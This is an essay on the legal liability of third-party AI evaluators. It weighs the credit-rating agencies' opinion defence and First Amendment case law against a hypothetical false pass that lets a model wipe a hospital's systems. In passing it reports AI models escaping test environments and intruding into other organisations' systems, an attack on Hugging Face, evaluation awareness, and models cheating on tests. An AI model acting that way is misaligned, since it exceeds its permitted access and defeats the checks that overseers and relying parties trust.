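# Liability Shields and the Opinion Defence for Third-Party AI Evaluators

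## What third-party AI evaluators do and who might sue them

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test AI models, or examine the companies that build them, and report the results to others. They are separate from the developer, the company that built the model, although the developer usually decides whether to give them access and sometimes pays for the work. Other people need these reports because they can seldom do the testing themselves. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that businesses adopting AI rarely have the information from the developer that a proper test would require. A person or company that acts on an evaluator's report without having hired the evaluator is a relying party.

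Some reports will be wrong. A false pass is a favourable report on an unsafe model, and a false alarm is an unfavourable report on a safe one. After a false pass, people who suffered losses may well sue the evaluator. The evaluator could respond with the opinion defence, which has long been used by credit rating agencies, the firms that grade the risk of bonds. The defence is that the assessment was an opinion, and nobody should owe damages merely because an opinion turned out wrong. How well it would work for an AI evaluator depends partly on what the evaluator produced.

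### Four kinds of output

An evaluator's simplest output is a score that measures a model's capability by a particular method. For its model GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests that included the "time horizon" of METR, an American nonprofit, and the Virology Capabilities Test of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. METR's measure estimates the length of the tasks a model can finish with a given reliability, based on how long they would take a skilled person. SecureBio's test covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Developers use such scores when deciding what safeguards a model needs, and researchers use them to compare models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats them as extra evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

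An evaluator who judges risk goes further, weighing scores and other evidence to conclude how likely serious harm is. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic, another developer, had issued in February. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker one, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. It found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion that the risk was "very low" on its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The review therefore makes two claims, one about the risk and one about the quality of the developer's evidence, and either could be wrong without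 the other. Boards, officials and the public are the natural readers of such judgements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers at once.

A compliance audit checks whether a developer has followed its own written safety framework. METR made such a finding in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want audits to check both a company's claims and its practices, and they list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need the results.

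A certificate is a formal finding that a model or system meets a stated standard. Buyers and regulators like certificates because they give a yes or a no. The certifiers considered here are independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems. Several American states have begun to build schemes for them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a verifier's finding should hold only for the version, uses and operating conditions written into its record, and should not carry over to an updated model or a different customer. For example, a certificate for a model that drafts emails gives a hospital almost no information about the same model with control of its servers. However, buyers who want a yes or a no are the least likely to read the conditions.

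### Charities, companies and government bodies

METR, SecureBio and the research laboratory Transluce are nonprofits. Transluce has 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities. Goodfire is a startup that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which models covertly work against their developers, and also offers a monitoring tool. The consultancy Accenture does its evaluation work through its AI business, Faculty. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. The Decoder reported that OpenAI gave CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, early access to an unreleased model in 2024.

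An evaluator's legal form can affect how much a plaintiff recovers. Federal law bars most claims against the United States that arise from misrepresentation, so a hospital misled by a CAISI report would probably recover nothing. Charities have no such general protection, because most American states have abolished or cut back the old rule that shielded them from negligence suits. But a small charity may have little money to pay damages, unlike a large firm such as Accenture.

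### The promises of autumn 2026

Demand for evaluators is about to jump. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this.

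On 3 December, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to deadlines for the accord, which previously had none. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and will have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they might audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The pledges are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced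 means of enforcement. None of the four layers covers who bears the loss if an auditor makes a mistake.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made a separate promise about embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give such a team "ongoing, employee-like access" (full passage quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*), and he committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed, on 12 September according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

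Anthropic began with Accenture, which it pays. However, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results.

OpenAI's version is narrower so far. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.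 According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that Transluce itself does not consider comparable to employee-like access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

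METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the ground that it could help competitors. A party relying on such a report cannot check its conclusions. The evaluator also can't do much beyond reporting. As Gyges complains, METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. An evaluator controls only its own words, and even those can be partly redacted, so lawsuits over false passes will mostly be about what it said.

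### A hospital, a patient and a favourable report

In a hypothetical case, developer D pays evaluator E $2 million to examine a new model, M. E reports that it found "no sign" that M takes destructive actions outside its task. Hospital group H, which has no contract with E, reads the report and deploys M. M then wipes H's systems, causing H $1.2 billion in property damage, 600 times E's fee. The failure also injures a patient, P, who never saw the report.

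The setting is invented, but this type of failure is plausible. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own.

E may have done careful work and still been wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise earlier, inside the developer, and risks that depend on the developer's procedures. It also lists evaluation awareness, which means that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. E may instead have been sloppy, for example by testing an older version of M without saying so. Or D may have misled E. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits,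 and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

All of these stories end with the same false pass and wiped systems, but they lead to different lawsuits. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. Negligence is the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. It requires a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or group of people. To win in negligence, H must therefore show both that E tested carelessly and that E owed H a duty of care, even though H was not a party to E's contract with D. Fraud is deceiving someone, deliberately or recklessly, into acting in a way that causes them loss. If E's staff had watched M delete files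 and left that out of the report, H would sue for fraud.

Lawmakers can change the outcome of such suits in several ways, which are often confused. Immunity bars a claim even if the defendant was careless. A presumption is something a court assumes without proof; if it is rebuttable, the court drops it once the other side disproves it. A safe harbour protects those who meet stated conditions. Suppose H can prove that E carelessly skipped half of its planned tests. If E has immunity from negligence claims, H's negligence claim still fails. If E has only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the proof rebuts it and the case continues. Under a safe harbour for evaluators who follow a published testing standard, the outcome depends on whether that standard required the skipped tests.

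### Three protections under one name

Protecting AI evaluation from lawsuits could mean at least three things, depending on who is protected and from whom.

One is protection for E against claims by H and P. This includes the opinion defence and any argument that E owed no duty to strangers. H can argue that it read E's words and acted on them, but P cannot, and would have to argue that E's carelessness endangered patients whether or not they had ever heard of E.

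Another is protection for D against H and P because E certified M. E's liability is a separate matter. D can always show a court E's report as evidence that it took care, but a statute could go further and turn the certificate into a presumption or an immunity. Developers have reason to want this. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has publicly disclaimed the idea, at least in principle, writing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". But a news post is not a waiver, and a developer facing a $1.2 billion claim would use whatever defence the law allowed.

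The effect of shielding E depends on whether the law also shields D. If the law protects only E, H and P can still pursue D, which probably has far more money. If it protects only D, E faces the whole claim, having earned $2 million. If it protects both, H bears its own loss and P can sue only H, which will argue that it relied on an expert report.

The remaining protection covers E when D sues over an unfavourable report. If E instead reports that M deletes files outside its task, H may decline to buy M, and D may sue E for the lost business. Keeping evaluators willing to publish bad news is a good reason to shield E from that suit, but it doesn't justify shielding E from a suit by H after a careless false pass. Brundage and colleagues seem to recognise this difference. They ask for "targeted" safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, available only to auditors who follow established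 best practice, and say these must not leave a liability gap.

An evaluator might also be sued for damage caused during the testing itself. If M had escaped from E's own test environment and wiped H's systems, H would be suing over E's conduct rather than its report, so the opinion defence would not help E. After incidents in test environments, OpenAI promised in August 2026 to review how it and its outside partners isolate and monitor risky evaluations.

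## The rating agencies' claim that a rating is a protected opinion

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The scale starts at AAA for the safest debts, and anything below BBB is "junk". Many investors have rules against buying junk, so a low grade can stop a bond from selling. *No "Market" for Truth* (Carr, 2018) reports that three firms, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, hold more than nine-tenths of the American ratings market.

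Judge Batchelder (2007), in *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc*, described how Moody's makes a rating. Analysts gather figures about the borrower, and a committee weighs them and votes on a grade. The borrower can check a draft for factual errors before Moody's publishes the grade with a short report. The borrower usually pays for the rating. Likewise, D paid for E's report on model M, and H used it to judge how M would behave in future. The lawsuits against rating agencies are therefore the closest test in American law of E's opinion defence.

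### From newspapers to actual malice

The defence begins by comparing a rating agency to a financial newspaper, since both gather information about companies and publish their views on them. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and a court order to pay damages counts as government action. Volokh (2009), a law professor whom a congressional committee had asked for a neutral analysis, points out that the amendment protects speakers in general, so a court seldom needs to decide whether an agency is "the press". The amendment covers speech about business as fully as speech about politics. The agencies' profits don't matter either, since most newspapers also try to make a profit.

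The agencies then argue that a rating is a prediction. A default on a AAA bond does not prove the grade false, because even very safe borrowers sometimes default. Batchelder called a Moody's rating "a predictive opinion, dependent on a subjective and discretionary weighing of complex factors". In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court gave full protection to opinions on matters of public concern that imply no provably false fact. If a rating fits that description, the plaintiff loses however careless the agency was.

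But agencies also publish facts, such as how much cash a company holds, and a court might decide that the grade itself implies facts. The agencies rely on *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect them if those facts are wrong. A city commissioner in Alabama had sued the newspaper over an advertisement that contained small errors about the treatment of civil rights protesters, and a jury had awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award. It held that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about his official conduct unless he proves actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to public figures. It worried that people who had to pay for every honest mistake would stop talking about things the public needs to hear.

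Actual malice is much harder to prove than carelessness. A speaker is reckless in this sense if they "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the statement. The plaintiff must also prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Volokh notes that even an "extreme departure from professional standards" would not be enough. If E skipped half of its planned tests, H could show negligence quite easily, but to show actual malice H would need something like an email in which E's staff doubted their own report.

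The agencies argue that ratings fall under this rule because the finances of a large borrower are a matter of public concern. That is plausible but may not be enough, because in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) the Supreme Court allowed states to award damages to private individuals for careless falsehoods about them, even on public matters. Volokh replies that the distinction between public and private figures exists for reasons specific to libel, and that an investor who trusted a rating is not claiming libel.

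This reply can also be used against the agencies, because *Sullivan* was a libel case too. Courts have since applied actual malice to other claims, often to stop plaintiffs from avoiding the libel rules by relabelling their complaint. But an investor who lost money on an AAA bond has no libel claim to relabel. This seems to me the weakest step in the defence, and the cases the agencies won early on did little to test it.

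### Borrowers who sued over their own ratings

Orange County, California, went bankrupt in December 1994. Its treasurer, Robert Citron, had borrowed heavily and bet the money on interest rates staying low. S&P had given the county's short-term debt its highest ratings. The county, which had paid for the ratings, sued S&P for breach of contract and professional negligence, arguing that lower ratings would have stopped Citron from borrowing. In *County of Orange v. McGraw Hill Companies, Inc*, Judge Taylor (1999) ruled that the county had to prove actual malice on both claims because the debt was a matter of public concern, both sides were free to publicise the ratings, and S&P had not signed away its constitutional protection.

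Taylor then looked at what S&P had known in each year. In 1993, its analysts had been "not totally comfortable" with Citron's investments, but that discomfort did not amount to actual malice. By May 1994, according to notes from a conference call, they knew of about $1 billion in paper losses and had heard that a further rise in interest rates could mean "disaster". S&P did not lower the grades afterwards. Taylor threw out the claims about the 1993 debt but let those about the 1994 debt continue.

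The county had been seeking $3 billion, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported, and it complained that the ruling "substantially raises the bar" for its case. In June 1999 it dropped the case in return for $140,000, a partial refund of its fees and less than 0.005% of what it had sought. FindLaw's *Independent Role of Rating Agencies Affirmed* presents this as a sound defeat for the county, but leaves out the claims that had survived. No court decided whether S&P had acted with actual malice in 1994. The county's case may have had other weaknesses, but the burden of proof was probably a large part of why it settled for so little.

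Moody's won a clearer victory in Colorado. In 1993, the Jefferson County school district hired two other agencies to rate its new bonds, and did not pay Moody's or give it up-to-date information. Less than two hours into the sale, Moody's published an article that called the outlook for the district's debt "negative". Buyers cancelled their orders, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate, which it said cost $769,000. The district accused Moody's of punishing it for hiring other agencies.

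In *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc*, Judge Henry (1999), writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the district's case. The district had not identified a specific false statement, and "negative outlook" was too vague to prove false. Moody's alleged motive did not matter because the First Amendment protects even spiteful speech. Henry did not need to consider actual malice because there was no provably false statement.

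However, Henry did not accept that calling a rating an "opinion" was enough to protect it. He compared Moody's to a lawyer who sells a formal opinion on who owns a property, and wrote that an agency should not escape liability if such an opinion had "materially false components". When the trial judge dismissed the case in 1996, the president of Moody's said that the firm's livelihood depended on First Amendment protection (Education Week, 1996).

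In the third case, the software company Compuware had paid Moody's $225,000 in rating fees. In August 2002, Moody's cut Compuware's rating by two levels, to junk. Compuware had $270 million in cash and had borrowed nothing under its credit line, but its revenues were falling and it was suing IBM, one of its most important partners. Compuware sued Moody's for defamation and breach of contract, and lost on both claims.

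Compuware did not contest that it was a public figure, so it had to prove actual malice on the defamation claim, and it could not. Moody's had asked Compuware about its dispute with IBM and received a one-paragraph reply with almost no facts. Moody's had also sent Compuware the draft report and made the only factual correction Compuware requested, deleting the word "Tivoli" from IBM's name.

The ruling that the contract claim required actual malice was more surprising, because no federal appeals court had previously required it for breach of contract. Compuware relied on a duty, implied by Michigan law, to do contracted work competently. The majority considered this in substance a negligence claim for injury to reputation. It stressed that an agency would not get this protection if it broke an express promise, for example by failing to deliver a rating.

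Judge Rogers dissented on this point. He argued that people can give up some of their freedom to speak by contract, and that Moody's had taken money for work that Michigan law required it to do with care. If Moody's wanted a lesser duty, it could have said so in the contract. I find Rogers more convincing, since the majority's rule can leave a customer who paid for incompetent work unable to get even a refund.

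None of these plaintiffs was an investor who had relied on a rating. The school district and Compuware complained about unfavourable assessments, which are easy to compare to libel. Orange County complained about a favourable one. Batchelder cited the county's case as similar to Compuware's, but wrote that S&P had called the county's finances "fundamentally unsound", when the county's complaint was that S&P had called them sound. The mistake matters because Batchelder's reasoning depended partly on the harm being to reputation, and H's case concerns only its losses.

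### Paying clients and private notes

Agencies did worse when their opponents could show that they had not behaved much like newspapers. In *In re Fitch* (2003), a bank suing the broker PaineWebber demanded documents from Fitch, which had rated the securities in dispute. Fitch refused, citing a New York law that lets journalists withhold their materials. A federal appeals court ruled against Fitch because it rated only its clients' deals, unlike a business newspaper, which covers whatever it finds newsworthy, and because Fitch's staff had helped to structure this deal.

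That ruling was about access to documents, not liability for a wrong rating, and the court left open whether a different agency could qualify as a journalist. Volokh lists decisions by other courts that gave Moody's and S&P the same kind of privilege. The comparison still poses a problem for E, because Moody's rated the Colorado school district uninvited, as a newspaper might, whereas D hired E to test M.

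*Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) provided another argument against the agencies' claim. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reporting firm, had wrongly told five subscribers that a small building contractor was bankrupt, after a teenage employee confused the contractor with one of its former workers. The subscribers had agreed not to pass the report on. The Supreme Court upheld an award of $350,000, most of it punitive, without requiring proof of actual malice, because the report did not involve a matter of public concern.

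The Court never clearly defined public concern. Volokh draws several considerations from the case, including whether the speech served only the speaker and its business audience, how few people received it, and whether the speaker had enough commercial incentive to keep speaking despite the risk of liability. He doubts that most of these count against the big agencies, because General Motors' solvency matters to far more people than a small builder's, and business magazines also have strong commercial incentives to keep publishing.

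Circulation proved the most useful of these considerations for investors. In 1996, in *LaSalle National Bank v. Duff & Phelps*, a federal court in New York gave less protection to a rating meant for private offering documents. The idea became much more prominent after the 2008 crisis, through a case about a structured investment vehicle called Cheyne. Such a vehicle sells short-term notes to buy longer-term assets, and Cheyne's assets included bundles of risky mortgages. Moody's and S&P gave its notes very high grades, but Cheyne went bankrupt in August 2007.

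Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other investors sued the agencies and Morgan Stanley, which had marketed the notes, for fraud. According to Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings* (2009), the investors alleged that the agencies had worked with Morgan Stanley to design notes that would earn the highest grades. They also alleged that the agencies were responsible for ensuring that Cheyne held enough top-rated assets, which it did not. The agencies' fees were more than three times the normal rate and depended on the notes getting the desired ratings, according to Insurance Journal.

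In September 2009, Judge Shira Scheindlin refused to dismiss the fraud claims. She accepted that the First Amendment usually protects ratings unless there is actual malice, but held that an agency loses this protection when it gives its ratings to "a select group of investors rather than to the public at large". Disclaimers that called the ratings opinions did not protect the agencies either, because an opinion could be challenged if the agency did not genuinely and reasonably believe it or if it had no basis in fact.

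In 2012 the agencies asked Scheindlin to end the case before trial. Carr reports that she treated a rating as a hybrid of fact and opinion, because investors understand it as a conclusion that a respected firm has drawn from analysing facts. She left it to a trial to decide whether the agencies had knowingly issued ratings that were not based on such analysis. The parties, including Morgan Stanley, settled for $225 million in 2013, before a trial took place.

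A federal judge in New Mexico reached the same conclusion in *Genesee County v. Thornburg* (2011), a suit by public pension funds over mortgage securities. He dismissed the claims against Moody's and Fitch because the funds had not alleged enough, but let the claims against S&P continue. He said the First Amendment did not bar them. Again, the ratings had appeared in offering documents for institutional investors.

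CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, extended the case against the agencies beyond fraud. According to the allegations set out by the California Court of Appeal in *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014), CalPERS bought about $1.3 billion of top-rated notes from Cheyne and two similar vehicles, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. CalPERS alleged that the vehicles kept the exact make-up of their assets secret, so investors could not check the ratings for themselves. It also alleged that an agency could earn $300,000 to $1 million for rating such a vehicle, compared with about $50,000 for an ordinary municipal bond of the same size.

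CalPERS sued for negligent misrepresentation, a claim for loss caused by relying on false information that was supplied without reasonable care, so it did not need to show that anyone had lied. According to the Daily Journal, the trial judge wrote in 2010 that the ratings were not a public concern but "an economic activity designed for a limited target". Only large, qualified investors could buy the notes, but the agencies had made the ratings available to a wider audience than the judge described, posting them on free public websites for several days and sending them to Bloomberg and Reuters.

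The agencies then invoked a California statute that lets courts quickly dismiss meritless suits aimed at speech on public issues. The Court of Appeal agreed that the statute applied but refused to dismiss the case, because CalPERS had shown a probability of winning, which requires only a claim with minimal merit. The agencies had argued that the First Amendment completely barred the suit, but this argument did not end the case. The court did not decide whether they had been negligent. CalPERS later settled with S&P for $125 million and with Moody's for $130 million.

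This case is the most encouraging one for H, because H may never be able to prove that E lied. But H would have to get around the circulation test, which oddly protects an agency that misleads the whole market but can leave it owing damages if it misleads only twenty investors. E would therefore be safer posting its report online than sending it to H under a confidentiality agreement.

Volokh observes that an adviser answers to one client, whereas an agency that publishes to everyone could face claims from many thousands of investors. That is a good argument for limiting the damages such a publisher can owe, but a weaker one for exempting it from damages altogether when it has been careless.

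### The government's fraud cases

The actual malice standard does little to protect an agency that has knowingly lied, because a knowing lie meets the standard. In February 2013, the US Justice Department sued S&P for fraud. It alleged that S&P had inflated its ratings of mortgage securities to keep the banks' business, while assuring investors that its ratings were objective and independent.

S&P replied that these assurances were puffery, the legal term for boasts so vague that no reasonable person would rely on them. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case that July. California sued separately under its laws on false advertising and business practices, and a state judge was also inclined to let the deceptive-conduct claims continue, according to Truthdig's *California May Be Able to Sue 'Deceptive' Standard & Poor's*.

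Puffery was an awkward defence for a rating agency, because it meant telling a judge that no sensible investor would have believed the agency's own claims of independence. FindLaw's account of the Orange County case, which mostly gives S&P's side, emphasises that markets look to S&P for "unbiased and independent opinions". In the Colorado case, as Henry noted, Moody's had written of the "proven objectivity" of its opinions. Evaluators advertise their independence too. If E called itself independent while D could veto its conclusions, H could sue over that claim without challenging the test results.

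In 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in a similar deal in 2017. Both firms accepted statements of fact about their conduct, but neither admitted breaking the law. Because they settled, no court ruled on whether they had committed fraud.

### What the courts decided

The agencies also won cases in which free speech hardly mattered. Five Ohio pension funds sued all three agencies over an alleged loss of $457 million on 308 mortgage-backed securities bought between 2005 and 2008. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2012, Orrick reported. The trial judge had held that Ohio's securities law did not make the agencies liable and, as Carr explains, that they owed investors no duty that could support a claim for negligent misrepresentation. An agency that owes no duty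 of care does not need a constitutional defence. E would surely argue that it likewise owed no duty to H.

No court in the cases above ordered an agency to compensate investors. The agencies' wins in Colorado, Michigan and Ohio were final judgments that appeals courts upheld. Most of their losses were refusals to end a case early. When deciding whether to dismiss a complaint, a judge assumes that its factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would add up to a valid claim. Scheindlin's rulings and the one in New Mexico came from trial courts, so other courts don't have to follow them. An appeals court ruled for CalPERS, but only to let its case continue.

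The settlements are harder to interpret. A firm that pays $1.375 billion presumably thinks it might lose, but it may also want to avoid years of damaging publicity. Carr found that, as of 2018, the Supreme Court had never decided whether credit ratings get full First Amendment protection.

Carr thinks a rating is at most commercial speech, the category that includes advertising, because the agency's speech is also its product. The government may ban misleading advertising altogether, so on this view a misleading rating would get very little protection. Carr also wants courts to consider what an agency knew when it issued a rating, as the Supreme Court did for companies' statements of opinion in *Omnicare* (2015).

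Volokh takes nearly the opposite view. He defines commercial speech as speech that proposes a sale, and says a rating does not become an advertisement because someone paid for it. This seems right to me, since newspapers also sell their own words and Carr's test would remove protection from a great deal of journalism. Carr's argument that ratings rest on factual claims is stronger. A court can examine those claims without deciding that the whole rating is an advertisement.

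But the protection Volokh argues for has exceptions, and they would cover some of the worst conduct alleged after 2008. He says that a review becomes advertising if the reviewer takes money for making it favourable. The fees in the Cheyne case, which allegedly depended on the agencies giving the desired ratings, look a lot like such payments. D's flat fee of $2 million would leave E protected, but a bonus for a clean report would not. Volokh also accepts that a professional who gives a client individual advice can be liable for malpractice. If H had hired E to judge whether M was suitable for H's wards, E could not claim the protection that a newspaper column has.

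Volokh also describes how Congress could avoid the constitutional problem. It could require certain transactions, such as bond sales, to come with an official report, and accept reports only from firms that had agreed to answer for negligence. Everyone else could still publish fully protected opinions, but those would not satisfy the requirement. He says this would be constitutional, but does not say it would be good policy. The same approach should work for AI. A state that licenses verifiers could make liability for careless work a condition of the licence, and E could then choose between the licence and the opinion defence.

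## Fact and opinion in AI evaluation reports

A court need not treat every sentence in E's report on model M alike. "M passed 46 of 50 tests" is a different sort of claim from "M is safe enough for hospitals". An American court would probably use two Supreme Court decisions, one about a newspaper column and one about a company selling shares, to separate protected opinions from statements that can make a speaker liable. No decided case seems to apply either decision to an AI evaluator. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone 2026) cites a count of nearly 100 AI liability cases, but those are against developers. Applying the two decisions to E is therefore reasoning by analogy, and a judge might reject some of it.

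### A wrestling coach and a pharmacy company

The newspaper case is the Supreme Court's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co* (1990). In 1974, a brawl broke out at a high school wrestling match in Ohio, and the state athletic association put the home team on probation. A court lifted the probation after hearing evidence from the team's coach, Michael Milkovich. The next day, a sports columnist wrote that Milkovich had lied under oath. Milkovich sued for libel, and Ohio's courts eventually threw out the case, ruling that the column was opinion. They reasoned in part that it had appeared on the sports page with the label "TD Says", after the columnist's initials.

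The Supreme Court revived the case. It refused to create a separate constitutional privilege for opinions, because "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". It asked instead whether anyone could prove the statement false. In this case someone could, by comparing what Milkovich had told the athletic association with what he later told the court. The Court contrasted this with the claim that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, which no evidence could settle.

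Some of the Court's other remarks should worry E. A speaker who lists the facts behind an opinion may still imply something false if those facts are wrong or incomplete. The Court also required proof of falsity only in cases against the media and left open whether other defendants get the same protection, so E, which is not a newspaper, can't be sure of getting it.

The other decision is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, had told investors that "we believe" its contracts were "in compliance with applicable federal and state laws". The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued as well. The funds relied on section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which required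 them to show an untrue statement of an important fact, or an omission that made Omnicare's statements misleading, but not an intent to deceive.

Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out wrong. But an opinion can still get its speaker into trouble in three ways:

- The speaker does not hold it. E writes "we believe M is safe" while its staff think the opposite.
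- It contains a false fact. E writes "we believe M is safe because it passed all 50 tests", when M passed 46.
- It omits facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect. E writes "we believe M is safe" without having tested M.

Kagan's example of an omission, as the law firm Seyfarth recounts, was a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Investors know that legal opinions can be wrong, but they expect some legal inquiry behind them. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone. There, the funds could point to their allegation that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned of a "heightened risk" in a particular contract.

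H could not sue under section 11 because it did not buy shares in E, but the Court's reasoning about omissions also draws on the ordinary law of misrepresentation. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, an opinion about facts the listener does not know may imply that the speaker knows enough to justify it. A court could apply the same reasoning to E, but H would still have to prove that E was at least careless.

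The two decisions fit together fairly well. *Milkovich* limits H to statements that H can prove false, and under *Omnicare*, a sentence that looks like pure opinion can contain such a statement. If E writes "we judge M to be safe", H will naturally assume that E tested the version of M on sale, and E's records could prove that assumption false.

### From test scores to certificates

Scores are the easiest statements to disprove. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that the model had solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve. Anyone with the test logs can check whether that is true. An evaluator makes a further claim when it says or implies what a score means outside the test. If E called its test a "hospital safety benchmark" and none of the tasks involved a hospital, H could argue that the name alone implied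 a false fact.

Estimates with a confidence interval are harder. An interval is not false just because the true value lies outside it, since a 95% interval should miss about one time in twenty. H would do better to challenge the data and assumptions behind the interval. METR's time horizons depend on how long people need for each task, which METR treats as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in those times and found that the intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could really be about 4 hours, or 23. The horizons' growth rate was much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

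METR's method also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A court would probably treat this as a disagreement between experts about method, in which no estimate is provably false. METR's staff have also warned readers, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". H would have a much stronger case if E had known that its interval left out a large error and had still presented the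 interval as covering all the uncertainty.

Good wording can show readers which way an error probably runs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests, and called the results "lower-bound estimates" because the monitor might have missed some cases. That description would still hold if more cheating were found later, but it might not if the monitor turned out to have flagged honest runs as cheating.

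The meaning of "we found no evidence of" depends on how hard someone looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) contains an example, though from a developer rather than an evaluator. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, it came across relevant transcripts that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and "found no other cases of similar or worse severity". If it had written in July that it had found no other cases, the sentence would have been literally true, but readers would have wrongly assumed that the search had covered all the relevant transcripts.

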